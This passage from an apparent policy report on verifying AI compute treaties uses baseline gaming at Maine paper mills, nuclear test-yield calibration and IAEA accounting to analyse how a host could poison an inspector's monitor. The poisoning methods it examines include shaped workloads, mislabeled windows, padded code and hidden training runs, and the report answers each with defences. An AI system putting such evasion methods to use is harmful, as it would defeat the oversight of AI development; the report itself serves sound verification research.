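After the five days, ISO New England recalculated the baseline daily as a weighted average of the old baseline and the latest readings. It left out any day when it had accepted the customer's offer, presumably so that real cuts in use wouldn't lower the customer's baseline. A customer whose offers were accepted every day could therefore keep its first baseline indefinitely.

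Rumford Paper ran a mill in Maine that used about 95 MW and generated nearly all of it on site. In 2007, Richard Silkman of CES proposed that the mill turn its generator down while ISO New England was measuring the baseline. On each of the five measurement days, the mill's draw from the grid rose to 30–45 MW shortly before the program's hours began at 7 a.m. and fell back to 5–10 MW when they ended at 6 p.m. The extra electricity cost about $120,000, which Silkman expected the mill to earn back within a week.

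The mill then went back to running its generator as usual. Almost every weekday it offered a reduction at the lowest price the rules allowed, $50 per megawatt-hour, and ISO New England almost always accepted. The mill earned $36,193 on the first day. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), the program paid $3.34 million in just over six months for reductions that never happened. A smaller mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, did much the same without CES. According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), Lincoln raised its draw from about 16 to about 19 MW, at a cost of about $10,000. The program paid $445,901 for Lincoln's supposed reductions.

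Both mills ran what this report calls, for data centers, a shaped workload. The meters were accurate and the mills did buy the electricity, so a check on the readings would have found no fault. FERC called it fraud because the mills had misrepresented their typical consumption and offered reductions they never meant to make. Its findings cite company emails and sworn testimony. A treaty inspector would probably have neither, and would have to judge the host's intent from the recordings alone.

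The recordings showed Rumford's draw from the grid jumping when the hours that counted toward its baseline began and falling back when they ended, even though the mill ran around the clock and used about as much electricity by night as by day. An inspector can look for this kind of mismatch by comparing calibration periods with the hours on either side. A more careful host would avoid it by keeping up the pretense outside the recorded hours, which the mills could have done at a higher cost.

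The rule that excluded accepted days made the distortion much more profitable. If ISO New England had updated the baseline every day, with each new day counting for 10% of the average, half of Rumford's inflation of the baseline would have disappeared within seven business days. Total payments would have been about ten times the first day's, or roughly $360,000, which is still three times what the extra electricity cost. Freezing a baseline stops the host from distorting it through later updates, as in drift poisoning, but it protects the inspector only if the baseline was accurate when frozen.

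ISO New England raised the minimum offer from $50 to $121 in February 2008. At the higher minimum, offers would be accepted less often and baselines would adjust more regularly. Constellation NewEnergy, which had enrolled both mills, had already told its customers that it feared some of them had used more electricity while ISO New England was setting their baselines. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) gives February 7 as the last day on which ISO New England accepted an offer from Lincoln. ISO New England's market monitors referred the cases to FERC a month later, but the penalties took much longer.

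| Firm | Cost of extra electricity | Its share of the payments | Penalty FERC set or approved in 2013 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumford Paper | $120,000 | $2,836,419 | $10 million | Agreed in bankruptcy to pay $3,036,419 in all |
| Lincoln Paper | $10,000 | $379,016 | $5 million | Bankruptcy claims for its share and the penalty, 2016 |
| CES | None | $166,841 | $7.5 million | $708,159 and the return of its share, 2020 |

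FERC's *Order to Show Cause and Notice of Proposed Penalty* (2012) proposed a $13.25 million penalty for Rumford. After the mill returned its share of the payments, the bankruptcy settlement left only $200,000 for the penalty. Silkman agreed to pay $600,000 thirteen years after he proposed the plan, according to FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2020*.

All the cases ended in settlements, and none of the firms admitted fraud. Rumford admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied that they amounted to fraud. CES maintained that it had broken no rules and that the program had a design flaw. Lincoln's chief executive told the Sun Journal, a Maine newspaper, that FERC's allegations were misplaced. Unless the treaty defined what counts as a representative sample of a host's work, a host that had shaped its workloads could make the same defense with a better case, since FERC could at least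 rely on a general law against market manipulation.

### The yield of a Soviet bomb

ISO New England's meters measured the disputed quantity directly, but inspectors under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty had to infer a test's yield from seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometers away. The treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

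van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain how seismologists estimated yields. They averaged the size of the waves over many stations to get a magnitude M, then used a formula fitted to explosions of known yield:

M = A + B log q + b,

where q is the yield in kilotons, A and B are constants, and b is a correction for the test site. The US fitted its formula to its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Hot rock deep beneath both sites absorbs much of the seismic energy, whereas the rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan does not. Without the right value of b, a Soviet test looks bigger than it was.

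American experts already knew that the error could be large. In 1965, the US exploded an 80-kiloton device called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

The treaty's drafters expected the host to supply the missing correction. Under the *Protocol to the Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, each side had to describe the geology of its test sites and give the yield, date, time, depth and location of two explosions from each geologically distinct area. The yields had to be as near as possible to the treaty's limit, and at least a tenth of it. Neither side had to carry out a test just for calibration. According to *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a White House text from 1976, the two explosions could be past tests or new ones. A government could therefore look through its records before choosing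 which explosions to report.

A falsely declared yield would have corrupted every later estimate. Suppose a host declares 100 kilotons for a calibration test that was really 125. The inspector computes b from the declared yield and gets too high a value, because the ground shook more than it would have from a 100-kiloton explosion. Every later test at the site then appears 20% smaller than it is, whatever the values of A and B, and an explosion of 187 kilotons is estimated at 150.

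A host could get a similar result without lying. Explosions of equal yield shake the ground by different amounts, depending on how well the surrounding rock transmits the blast. If a government declared the true yields of two tests that had produced unusually strong waves, the correction would again be too high, and later tests in ordinary rock would look too small. The exchange of geological data offered some protection, but with only two tests per area, a selective choice could skew the correction a great deal.

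Neither trick could affect the dispute that followed, because the protocol tied the exchange to ratification and the US did not ratify. The two sides handed over the data only in June 1988, more than twelve years after the treaty took effect. Until then, the Americans used their own estimate of b and argued among themselves about it. The seismologists Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes concluded that the seven largest Soviet explosions between 1976 and 1982 had all been close to 150 kilotons. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*, those who believed the Soviets were cheating claimed yields of 260 to 800 kilotons. The US government described Soviet violations as "likely".

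van der Vink and Paine side with Sykes and Cifuentes. With the best correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, but by no more than ordinary scatter would produce if every test had obeyed the limit. They accuse opponents of a complete test ban of exaggerating the uncertainty to delay one. Both had taken part in the debate: Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and van der Vink had directed the congressional study Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988). Even so, the physical case for a correction is strong, and LONGSHOT had shown the size of the error on American soil.

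The uncorrected Nevada formula made an inspected state appear to be cheating when it may have been complying. Kimpson's classifier, trained on separate recordings, also raised false alarms on permitted prefill. An inspector who refuses all data from the host can therefore end up with a reference that fits a different site, and critics of the treaty can cite the resulting false alarms as proof of cheating.

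Both governments eventually agreed to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which Soviet specialists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada in August and American specialists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. The US used CORRTEX, which relies on a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. The US had promoted CORRTEX for several years because it considered distant seismic readings too inaccurate. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, describes the US shift toward this method.

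The method requires data on the rock around the explosion, but not on the thousands of kilometers of rock between the test site and a distant station. Seismic stations also recorded the two explosions, so each side had a calibration point at the other's site that did not depend on the host's claims. The host still chose the device, the date and the hole, but it could not determine what the visitors' cable recorded as long as the visitors controlled the equipment.

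The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2024) credits the experiment with making ratification possible in December 1990. The Center says the final rules provided for seismic and cable measurements of tests with planned yields above 50 kilotons, and on-site inspections of those above 35 kilotons. The parties had stopped relying on two declared calibration tests.

Independent estimates could later also serve as a check on the host's records. *Multivariate Seismic Calibration for the Novaya Zemlya Test Site* (1992) compared Soviet yield figures for more than 40 explosions with estimates that other researchers had made from seismic data. A government that wanted to falsify such a long list would have had to keep it consistent with seismic records it did not control.

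In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recommends similar joint tests of AI monitors before governments commit to negotiating positions. He cites an international group of seismologists who spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the treaty banning all nuclear tests, and warns that there is not that much time with AI. He also expects some objections to an AI treaty to be attempts to block it disguised as engineering requirements, much as van der Vink and Paine believe happened with seismology.

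A joint test on AI chips could measure how a known job appears in power draw or memory use at the host's site, just as the Kazakh test showed how a known yield appeared on a seismograph. This would help an inspector recognize the job again, but it would not reveal which jobs the host would run if nobody were watching, which an anomaly detector also has to learn. The test ban needed no such information because the treaty set a fixed limit for explosions that did not depend on the host's usual behavior. The treaty allowed only for one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year.

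### Choosing a genuine warhead

Future disarmament treaties may require inspectors to confirm that an object a state hands over for dismantlement is a real warhead. A state that wants to keep its weapons has an incentive to hand over a fake. Inspectors could check a few general properties, such as whether the object contains plutonium, but a fake might share them. Researchers have therefore concentrated on comparing the object with a reference warhead, which they call a template or "golden copy". The inspected state has to supply the reference because no one else has its warheads.

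The host also wants to keep the design secret. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a way for inspectors to learn whether two objects match and nothing else. *ZKPs* (2020), a review of such methods, describes a version with photographic film. The host exposes two films in advance to a negative of the warhead's radiograph (an image made by passing radiation through it) and seals them in boxes. Radiation then passes through the template onto one film and through the other object onto the second. If everything matches, the positive and negative images cancel and both films come out a uniform gray.

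The inspectors decide which film goes with which object. A host that had prepared one film to suit a fake would escape detection in about half the rounds, so its chance of escaping over five rounds is one in 32. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes a working apparatus based on this idea. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) presents a newer design that hides the warhead behind a mask of unknown composition and removes the need to authenticate digital equipment.

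None of this helps if the template is fake. Two identical fakes produce two gray films every time, and extra rounds only make the inspectors more confident in a wrong answer. Because of the secrecy, the inspectors also cannot examine the template to see whether it looks like a weapon. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) states that every measurement "hinges on the authenticity of the template".

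Glaser, Barak and Goldston suggested taking the template from a deployed missile that the inspectors pick at random. In the procedure outlined in the report on the 2017 experiment, inspectors would arrive unannounced at a launch site of their choice and take a warhead from a missile on active duty. The template's authenticity would then depend on the host's need for a working deterrent, which fake warheads would weaken, and on the host not knowing which missile the inspectors would choose.

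If 5% of the deployed warheads of one type were fakes, a template made from one randomly chosen warhead would be fake 5% of the time. If inspectors chose two warheads, both would be fakes about once in 400 attempts, and comparing them would expose a pair with one real warhead and one fake. To have a 50% chance of getting a fake chosen when inspectors pick only one, the host would have to disarm half its missiles of that type.

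This solution is incomplete because inspectors would have to keep the chosen warhead under observation from the launch site to the laboratory, and a state might refuse to reveal how its warheads move. The 2017 experiment leaves the full solution open because it would require classified knowledge of how a country tracks its stockpile.

Data center inspectors could apply the same principle by drawing calibration windows at random from months of ordinary operation instead of recording during an announced visit. To bias the calibration, the host would have to alter its work throughout those months, while customers were using the system. Rumford's plan would likewise have cost far more if Rumford had not known the five days in advance.

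But the protection is much weaker for a percentile threshold than for a warhead, because the host only has to plant jobs in a share of the baseline slightly larger than the false-alarm rate. At a 1% rate, that takes about an hour and 40 minutes of each chip's time during a one-week visit. If the inspectors sample at random from a whole year, it takes about fifty times as long, but still less than four days. The planted jobs could also be useful permitted work such as fine-tuning, whereas a fake warhead is useless as a weapon for as long as it sits on the missile.

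Warheads of one type are also built to be alike and stay the same from year to year, whereas permitted workloads differ from one another and change over time. Even Kimpson's decode recordings varied from day to day, so one authentic recording could not serve as a reference the way one authentic warhead can.

### Weighing the operator's drums again

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. It relies heavily on the plant operators' own records and does not require a genuine object for comparison. Its inspectors remeasure some of the declared items with their own equipment and use the differences to correct the whole account.

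The operator's account is a balance over a fixed period. Material unaccounted for, or MUF, is

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If the operator is honest and the instruments are perfect, MUF is zero. Real measurements contain errors, so MUF is usually a little above or below zero. An operator who has removed material can hide the loss by overstating the closing stock, which brings the balance back to zero.

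To test the declared figures, inspectors sort the items into groups of similar ones and select a random sample from each. For a group of N items from which they measure n, the difference statistic is

D = (N / n) × Σ (Oᵢ − Iᵢ),

where Oᵢ is the operator's figure for item i and Iᵢ is the inspector's. This scales up the average discrepancy in the sample to the whole group. The inspectors then add up the results for all the groups, with a plus sign for opening stock and receipts and a minus sign for shipments and closing stock, as in the balance itself. MUF − D is the inspectors' own estimate of how much material is missing.

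Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of uranium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 900 kg, and declares a closing stock of 600 kg in 200 drums of 3 kg each. MUF is zero. The inspectors measure 20 drums at random and find an average of 2.9 kg. The differences add up to 2 kg, so for this group

D = (200 / 20) × 2 = 20 kg.

Closing stock is subtracted in the balance, so if the other groups show no discrepancy, the total is D = −20 kg. Then MUF − D = 0 − (−20) = 20 kg, which means the account was short by 20 kg even though it seemed to balance.

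Chance alone would rarely produce such a result. If each comparison has a random error of 0.1 kg, the standard error of D is 200 × 0.1 / √20, or about 4.5 kg. A fault in the inspectors' instrument would be a bigger problem because it affects every drum in the same direction. If the instrument read 1% low, it would create an apparent shortage of 6 kg even if the plant's declarations were accurate. The inspectors therefore have to calibrate it against their own standards.

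An operator could instead take all the material from a few drums. Emptying seven drums removes 21 kg, and a random sample of 20 would miss all seven 47% of the time. Doubling the sample to 40 lowers this to 20%. Inspectors therefore check many items with a quick, rough instrument that can detect an empty drum, and fewer items with a precise one that can detect a small shortfall. Choosing sample sizes for AI recordings involves a similar trade-off, which should be covered with the calibration procedure.

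The method has limits at large plants. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount a state would need for one bomb. In a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, so the balance alone could not rule out the loss of several bombs' worth. The agency also uses seals, cameras and more frequent checks. The equivalent for a data center would be to combine a statistical baseline with other evidence.

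The operator has the same incentive to distort the account as a treaty host, but the procedure makes that hard to do. The operator must commit to a figure for every item before knowing which ones the inspectors will check. The inspectors choose the sample and measure it with instruments the operator does not control. ISO New England's program had a reliable meter but let the mills know which days would count, while the 1974 protocol let the host choose the calibration tests and report their yields.

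A version of D could help inspectors detect claimed work that never ran, a problem that limits how much they can conclude from energy use. Suppose a host declares 10,000 jobs and the inspectors rerun 100 of them, selected at random, on hardware they trust. If the rerun jobs need on average two chip-hours less than the host declared, then D for all 10,000 jobs is 20,000 chip-hours, which the host could have spent on hidden training. The reruns would also expose false labels. But inspectors can't go back and measure a finished computation as they can a drum in storage. The host would have to save enough information to repeat each job exactly, and the inspectors would need proof that the saved version was the one that ran.

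Shaped workloads would still pass. A drum that really contains 3 kg of uranium does not distort estimates of what the other drums contain, but a genuine fine-tuning job can raise the alarm threshold for all later workloads. Rerunning the job would not reveal this, just as a second meter on the Rumford mill's grid connection would have given the same readings as the first on all five days, leaving D at zero.

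## What makes reference data independent of the host

The electricity meters at the New England mills were accurate, but the mills decided what they recorded. An inspector can likewise use a trustworthy instrument and still end up with reference data that serves the host. To find out where the host's influence could enter, an inspector can ask four questions:

1. Who chose the workload?
2. Who owns the chips that ran it?
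3. Who took the measurements?
4. Who can confirm what ran?

### Why one good answer is not enough

Suppose an inspector clamps a current probe to a host's chip and records an hour of what the host declares to be inference, divided into 720 five-second windows. The host can't alter the readings, but if the inspector can't confirm what ran, the host can spend 40 seconds of that hour fine-tuning a model. Those eight windows are more than 1% of the total, which is enough to let the host control a threshold set at a 1% false-alarm rate.

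The inspector then reruns the recorded jobs on trusted hardware and discovers the false label. The host can avoid this by declaring the fine-tuning, which the treaty permits. The threshold ends up the same, because the host still chose the workload.

If the inspector writes the job instead, the host still owns the chips and sets their clock speed, power limit and cooling, all of which affect power draw. It might also run a second job at the same time. The host loses its direct influence only when the inspector runs its own jobs on its own machines. But those recordings describe the inspector's machines and the inspector's idea of normal work, so they may not fit the host, as with the Nevada formula for Soviet tests.

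### Five sources compared

| Source of reference data | Who chose the workload | Who owns the chips | Who took the readings | Who can confirm what ran | What the host can still distort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared jobs run under inspection | Host | Host | Inspector | Inspector, by rerunning jobs | The mix of jobs and their settings |
| Inspector-written jobs on the host's chips | Inspector | Host | Inspector | Inspector, in part | Chip settings, hidden work alongside |
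| Inspector's cluster of the same chip model | Inspector or host | Inspector | Inspector | Inspector | Code it supplies, and chips its own industry made |
| Recordings from other states | Other states | Other states | Other states or inspector | Depends on checks there | Its own share and its allies' |
| Chip physics and compute accounting | Host | Host | Inspector | Inspector, by rerunning jobs | Efficiency figures, claims of work that never ran |

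Declared jobs fit the site best, and an inspector with a probe and a way to rerun them can answer the last two questions well. But the host still decides which jobs run that week, how often, and how many requests the chips process at once.

When the inspector writes the reference jobs, the host no longer chooses them. The inspector knows what each job should produce, so a correct output shows that the job ran, but it doesn't rule out another job running at the same time. Baker and colleagues suggest that a monitoring device could upload enough data to fill a cluster's memory and then check that the cluster can return it. If the inspector did this with all the memory the reference job leaves free, a second job would have little room. Inspector-written jobs are more useful for testing a monitor than for defining normal activity, because the host's customers will be using other models.

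On the inspector's own cluster, the host can influence the data mainly through the chips. These must be the same model as the host's, and a chip from the host's industry could contain a hidden circuit that makes it behave differently when the inspector uses it. Baker and colleagues propose several checks, such as converting the host's code to run on hardware from another supplier. This would catch a chip that gives wrong answers but not one that gives right answers while drawing unusual power. To detect the second kind, the inspector would need a model of how much power the chip should draw. Fully emulating the chip is impractical, because one of their interviewees put the overhead at about 10,000 times. Even with untampered chips, the fit can fail when the recordings come from other workloads and sessions, as the GPU experiments showed.

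Recordings from other states dilute the host's influence. If the host and five other states supply equal amounts of data, and those five are honest and do similar work, Kloft and Laskov's ceiling lets the host move a shared baseline by at most 0.2 radii. If one of the five helps the host, the ceiling rises to 0.5 radii. Pooling the data doesn't protect a percentile threshold, which the host can control with far less than one-sixth of the data. The inspector could instead set a separate threshold from each state's data and use the median. With seven states, three dishonest ones could push that median no higher than the highest honest threshold.

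However, every contributor to a pooled baseline would also be a host. Any that planned to cheat would benefit from a loose monitor, so an honest majority is not guaranteed. Contributors would also have to show one another recordings of their own facilities, and their work might differ so much that the pooled baseline would be too wide for the monitor to catch anything.

### What chip physics can settle

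Compute accounting needs no recordings of normal activity. The inspector counts how many chip-hours the host had available and subtracts those that its declared work needed. One of the methods that Baker and colleagues describe uses

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization),

where utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the job achieves. Suppose a chip can do 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour and the host declares 9 × 10²³. At 50% utilization, which Baker and colleagues describe as common for training, the declared work accounts for 500,000 chip-hours.

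Utilization can vary from under 1% to about 90%, so the result depends heavily on where the inspector gets the figure. If it comes from the host's recordings, the host can poison this baseline just as it can poison a power signature, by running its jobs at 40% during calibration. The inspector will then credit the same work with 625,000 chip-hours. If the host later runs at 60%, it needs only about 417,000 and has about 208,000 left for hidden training.

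Only the physical maximum of 100%, which gives 250,000 chip-hours, does not depend on anyone's recordings. But measured against that maximum, an honest host running at 50% would seem to have half its chip-hours unexplained. Baker and colleagues would estimate a realistic best case from similar clusters and theoretical models, and help honest hosts reach it. Because the chip's designer might be working with the host, they would also check the stated peak speed by comparing the chip with known ones or by stripping it down and scanning its circuits.

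A host can also inflate its declared work. It might claim to have run one job several times, submit code padded with calculations it never ran, or declare inference whose answers it could predict with less compute. Baker and colleagues would look for duplicates, examine the code, and require the host to reproduce intermediate results as well as final ones. They consider padded code the hardest to catch. Kimpson and colleagues' limit on hidden work has the same weakness.

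### Rerunning recorded jobs

Re-execution can show that the declared work ran. For training, the host saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data it used in between. The inspector picks two consecutive copies at random, repeats the training steps from the earlier one, and checks that the result matches the later one. For inference, the inspector reruns a random sample of requests and compares the answers with the originals.

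A match shows that the declared job would produce the declared result, but the host might have reached the result another way. Baker and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, that nobody could in practice have produced the record without doing the work. A host might join pieces of different training runs into one record. Only the few steps at the joins would fail a check, and a random sample would probably miss them, so the inspector also needs a test that takes little enough compute to run on every step. The host's "training" code might also load a finished model hidden in its data instead of training on the data. An inspector can counter this by requiring training code to follow a standard structure and running each part separately from the rest.

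Baker and colleagues warn that researchers have tested such defenses only in limited experiments, and that a new attack might get past them.

An honest host's results must also be repeatable. Chips round off numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different answers. Baker and colleagues would have the host record its random seeds and use whole-number arithmetic for inference. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that whole-number arithmetic is unnecessary. A host would need to record only the chip type, the exact model, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the number of requests processed together changes while the model is running.

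### Records the host cannot rewrite

To make sure that the host can't change a record before the rerun, Cankaya would fix it in advance with hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and finding other data with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. The procedure works as follows:

1. A network tap, a device that copies traffic from a cable, sits where data enter and leave a group of chips. It hashes the traffic in small batches without interpreting it.
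2. The hashes leave through a glass splitter that gives the host and the inspector the same signal. Both store them and note when they arrived.
3. The host recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
4. The host keeps the original traffic, or the means to reproduce it, and writes a manifest that lists which hashes belong to which job.
5. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random. The host has to deliver the matching traffic to a secure room inside its own facility.
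6. Computers in the room check the traffic against the hashes and the manifest, rerun the job, and test whether it obeyed the rules.

A host that can't produce traffic matching a hash fails the check outright. If the traffic matches but the rerun gives a different result, an investigation follows, because the host may have lied about the job or something may have broken.

The host has to commit itself before it knows which records the inspector will choose, just as a nuclear plant operator has to declare the weight of every drum. If a share p of the records is false and the inspector checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

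1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 300 checks, an inspector has a 95% chance of catching a host that falsified 1% of its records, however many records there are. A host needs to falsify about 1% of the labels to control a threshold set at a 1% false-alarm rate.

The rerun can use fast chips that the inspector does not trust. A simple, secure device gives the fast chip the job's inputs but withholds the result that the host declared, then compares the two results. A compromised chip can't fake a match because it never receives the declared result. But this protects only the result. If the inspector also used the rerun to record a reference signature, a compromised chip could still compute the correct result while distorting its power draw to corrupt the signature.

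Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed the tap in more detail in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Their device also overwrites spare fields in network traffic, where a host could hide messages, with random numbers that both parties help generate. They note that a tap on a data center's outside connection stops the host from getting a hidden job's results out unnoticed, but does not directly prevent the job.

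That is a serious gap for calibration. A hidden training run that sends nothing out would add its power draw to the baseline while leaving the tap's record complete and correct. The inspector would also need compute accounting to check that the declared jobs left no chips free for such a run.

The inspector also has to match each job to the right stretch of the power recording. Cankaya would let the host's equipment release the hashes in batches or at random moments, so that their timing can't carry secrets. If the delay exceeded a few seconds, the inspector couldn't tell which five-second windows belonged to which job.

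### Why a true record can still mislead

Hash checks and reruns don't catch a shaped workload, meaning real jobs that the host chose to skew the baseline. If the host declares a small fine-tuning job during calibration, the hashes match and the rerun succeeds. Checking 3,000 jobs instead of 300 makes no difference, since every one of them is genuine.

Fixed records give the inspector a history that the host cannot rewrite. If the host fine-tuned for 5% of the calibration week and 0.1% of every other week, the inspector would see the difference in the manifests. But the host could fine-tune for 5% of every week, and the inspector would have no grounds to object.

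Shaped workloads matter less if the inspector judges each job by its own record instead of against a baseline of normal activity. One permitted fine-tuning job then doesn't make the next one look normal. The host has to either leave a covert run out of the manifest, which produces unexplained traffic or chip-hours, or declare it as something else, which a rerun can expose. The expected chip-hours are still a kind of baseline, as the utilization example shows, but a much narrower one.

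### Whether coarse signals are enough

Scher and Thiergart's proposal assumes that coarse signals such as power draw become usable once inspectors have labeled examples from the host's own machines. Cankaya expects that totals alone, such as the number of operations in a training run or the share of computing used for training, will not be enough to catch covert AI development or use, and wants evidence that can identify every pass data make through a model.

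The two positions partly concern different treaties. Cankaya is considering rules that would require AI systems to reason in a form people can read, allow only approved models, and ban uses such as covert influence campaigns. The hardest breach to catch would be an approved model put to a forbidden use. Power draw can't reveal this because it doesn't depend on the topic the model is working on. Scher and Thiergart welcome that independence because it protects secrecy, but it also hides forbidden topics.

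A cap on training that leaves inference unrestricted is much less demanding to verify. Baker and colleagues consider classifying workloads from high-level measurements too coarse to fully meet any of their verification goals, but they accept that a rule about development alone may need only a reliable way to separate development from other computing. Signatures from individual chips are also more detailed than the totals Cankaya criticizes. With an honest baseline, Kimpson's monitor caught all 188 hidden training episodes.

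Cankaya's claim therefore seems right for demanding rules but too strong for a simple cap. No experiment has tested it, and Cankaya asks readers whether evidence on every job is too ambitious. On poisoning, though, the evidence favors Cankaya, because a few mislabeled windows made Kimpson's monitor miss the closest hidden run. Reading the code, as Scher and Thiergart propose, might not reveal such false labels, but reruns could. Even an inspector who later relied on coarse signals would therefore need part of Cankaya's system during the calibration visit.

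### Cost and readiness

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates workload classification as deployable now if the host cooperates, but as needing more engineering if the host might cheat. The sensors are simple, but Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping the margin of error small could require one for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

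Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept a monitoring system that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. These figures are targets rather than estimates from a working system. Stock exchanges and security agencies already use network taps, but nobody has built the full device the design calls for. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around both taps and sensors until research advances substantially.

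A longer-term option is to build the monitor into the chip or its casing, where it could observe the work most closely. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, estimate that once a manufacturer starts work, chips with built-in monitors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace other chips in leading AI development. Adding monitors to existing chips would be faster, but an attacker might separate them from the chips more easily.

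| Approach | Main cost | What the host has to expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors with labeled on-site recordings | Up to one sensor per chip, plus code reviews | Code during visits, signatures afterwards | Usable with cooperative hosts |
| Inspector-written jobs on the host's chips | Lost chip time | Access to its machines | Needs agreed jobs and safeguards |
| Inspector's own cluster | Copies of small parts of the host's hardware | Code and data, under its supervision | Secured clusters still to be built |
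| Recordings from other states | Sensors and checks in every contributing state | Its own recordings, to other states | Needs an agreement to share |
| Compute accounting | Meters, reruns and efficiency studies | Work totals and rerun samples | Efficiency estimates still rough |
| Taps, hashes and a secure room | Target of under 10% of hardware cost | Hashes outside, full data inside the room | Parts exist, whole system untested |
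| Monitors built into chips | Chip redesign | Records of work to an auditable monitor | Years away |

### The host's secrets

A host has good reason to object to some of these methods. An inspector's program could search the host's chips for model files or its systems for weaknesses, and an inspector's device could hide a transmitter. The recordings are sensitive too. Cankaya describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which an AI system used power, memory and temperature readings to judge whether a chip was training and how large the model was. A library of labeled signatures could therefore reveal the size of a host's models, even if it revealed nothing about their content.

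Inspectors could write a job that uses a published model and published data, and run it on chips disconnected from the rest of the facility. The parties could erase the memory before and after the job. Cankaya estimates that erasing takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a few hundred chips, and hours for their solid-state drives.

The host would also want to read the program first, but it could then recognize the job and treat it specially. Baker and colleagues see the same conflict in all verification tools and suggest publishing some details and keeping others secret. For calibration jobs, the parties could approve a large set in advance and let the inspector choose from it at the last minute.

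For recorded jobs, the host's main protection is that its data never leave the site. Cankaya's secure room holds at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. All receive the same inputs, and nothing leaves the room unless their results agree. If there is no problem, the output is just the list of hashes the computers checked.

A dishonest inspector could still leak one bit each time it deliberately made its computer fail, so the parties would agree on how many faults to tolerate. Cankaya sets a stricter standard for this room than for the data center around it. A few leaked bits could matter when the inspector's computers are handling the host's secrets, whereas a slow hidden channel out of the host's servers might carry too little to be useful. The room might need only three server racks, which would make it easier to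 guard.

The host may not want to keep the data, because users' requests can include medical records or government intelligence. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping it costs about 0.01% as much as running the model. To reduce the risk of leaks, they suggest exempting small customers, letting large ones keep their own records, or deleting everything after a few days.

Early deletion would prevent an inspector from re-examining a suspicious baseline months later. A treaty could limit long-term storage to the jobs used to build the baseline, which might be only a week's work.

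Cankaya hopes that zero-knowledge proofs will eventually replace the secure room. Such a proof would let the host show that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model or the user's request. In one published system, a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters took 803 seconds on one GPU. Cankaya calculates that, at that speed, 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could make enough proofs each day to rule out a share of false claims above 0.028% with 95% confidence.

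The proofs use whole numbers, while AI chips mostly calculate with rounded decimals, so the proofs don't yet reproduce a real job exactly. Most current systems also require the host to publish the model's architecture, which the host may want to protect as much as the model itself.

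## A calibration procedure that limits the host's influence

No single source of reference data is both independent of the host and a good fit for its machines, so an inspector has to combine several. The order also matters, because a host that can add workloads after the first recordings can influence the later ones. Parts of such a procedure have already been published. Scher and Thiergart propose recording permitted jobs on site, Kimpson gives rules for recording them and testing the monitor, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends short-notice inspections that rely on random samples. The sequence below combines these proposals with steps that follow from the arithmetic of contamination and drift.

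| Step | Attack it answers | Basis | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the rules, software versions and list of declared workloads | A workload added halfway through | Kimpson proposes the full list; closing it early is an inference | The host writes the list |
| Draw machines and times at random | Shaping only while inspectors record | Published, for checks on chips | Shaping all year |
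| Record over several sessions and re-execute a random sample | False labels | Published by Kimpson and by Baker and colleagues; the sample sizes are inferences | Shaped jobs with true labels |
| Set the threshold from jobs the inspector chooses | Planted high-scoring windows | Inference from Kimpson's contamination tests | Whether those jobs fit the host's real work |
| Compare each job with an efficient run | Jobs shaped by wasteful settings | Inference from Baker and colleagues' compute accounting | Useful jobs that resemble training |
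| Run known training and see if the alarm goes off | Any silent failure | Published by Kimpson; the number of tests is an inference | Disguises nobody has tried |
| Freeze the first reference and cap total movement from it | Drift poisoning | Inference from Kloft and Laskov's bounds | Honest change |
| Repeat the training tests before every update | A poisoned update | Inference from Kimpson's tests | Disguises nobody has tried |
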